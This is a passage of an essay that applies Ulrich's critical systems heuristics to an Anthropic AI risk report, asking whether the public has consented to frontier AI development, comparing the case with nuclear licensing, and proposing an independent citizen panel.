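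The second survey, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), is about what people want, and its title gives the main finding. It comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that normally polls US adults from a randomly recruited panel. People who think AI is moving too fast might favour a ban, a slower schedule or just better rules for schools, so the result doesn't show that they support Sanders's bill. But it does make it hard to assume that society has accepted the current pace.

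In Ulrich's terms, Anthropic's question was in the "is" mode and AP-NORC's was in the "ought" mode, so better information about AI might close the first gap and widen the second. Both surveys also covered only the United States, so neither sample included the nurse in Nairobi.

### Is a risk report the place for this?

Anthropic could reply that a technical document is the wrong place to settle these questions. Its specialists know about monitors and pathogens but have no authority to decide what humanity wants, and a company that claimed to represent everyone would be more alarming than one that kept to its subject. Anthropic could add that elected governments can forbid its work if they choose.

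Ulrich would accept most of this. On approving a plan, he and Reynolds write that professionals "cannot delegate this act of approval to themselves", and that no expertise can justify it. Professionals can disclose their assumptions, the possible consequences and the alternatives, and leave approval to the people concerned. So the reply is a good reason for Anthropic not to settle the question of legitimacy. But Anthropic has already answered it, concluding in February that its work passed a "societal" cost-benefit test and, according to Mowshowitz, reaching the same kind of conclusion in August.

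In nuclear power, arguing that a plant is safe is separate from giving the people it affects a say. The operator makes the technical argument and isn't expected to show that the public consents. But the plant also needs a licence from a regulator, and in the United States people whose interests the licence may affect can ask for a hearing. The laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure, so the Risk Report has no comparable process to feed into. A legislature's failure to ban something is also weak evidence that people consent to it, especially people who can't vote for that legislature.

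| Question | Is | Ought, by Anthropic's stated aims | Ought, by its critics or the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Nobody has the job; trustees, reviewers, politicians and campaigners each do part of it | Somebody who can say whether the benefits reach all of humanity | An advocate whom the company didn't choose and can't dismiss, with access to the evidence |
| Emancipation | People can read, comment and report incidents | An informed public and governments that set the rules | A right to reject the risk itself and to receive a public answer |
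| Worldview | Powerful AI is coming, and careful developers should be at the front | The same, with openness about the costs of being there | A public decision on whether to build such systems, with present harms counted |

The easiest improvement would be for Anthropic to revise one sentence to say that its work passes the company's *own* cost-benefit test, and to name the groups who had no part in that test. This would limit the claim to what the company is entitled to say.

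Providing a witness for the people affected would take more effort. An independent organisation could choose a panel by lot from several countries and pay for an adviser who could read the unredacted text in confidence. The panel would question the draft, and Anthropic would publish the panel's objections with a reply to each. The organisers should expect few answers about legitimacy at first, as in Guyana, and let people object anonymously. Anthropic would also have to say in advance what it would do if the panel accepted every risk estimate and still said no.
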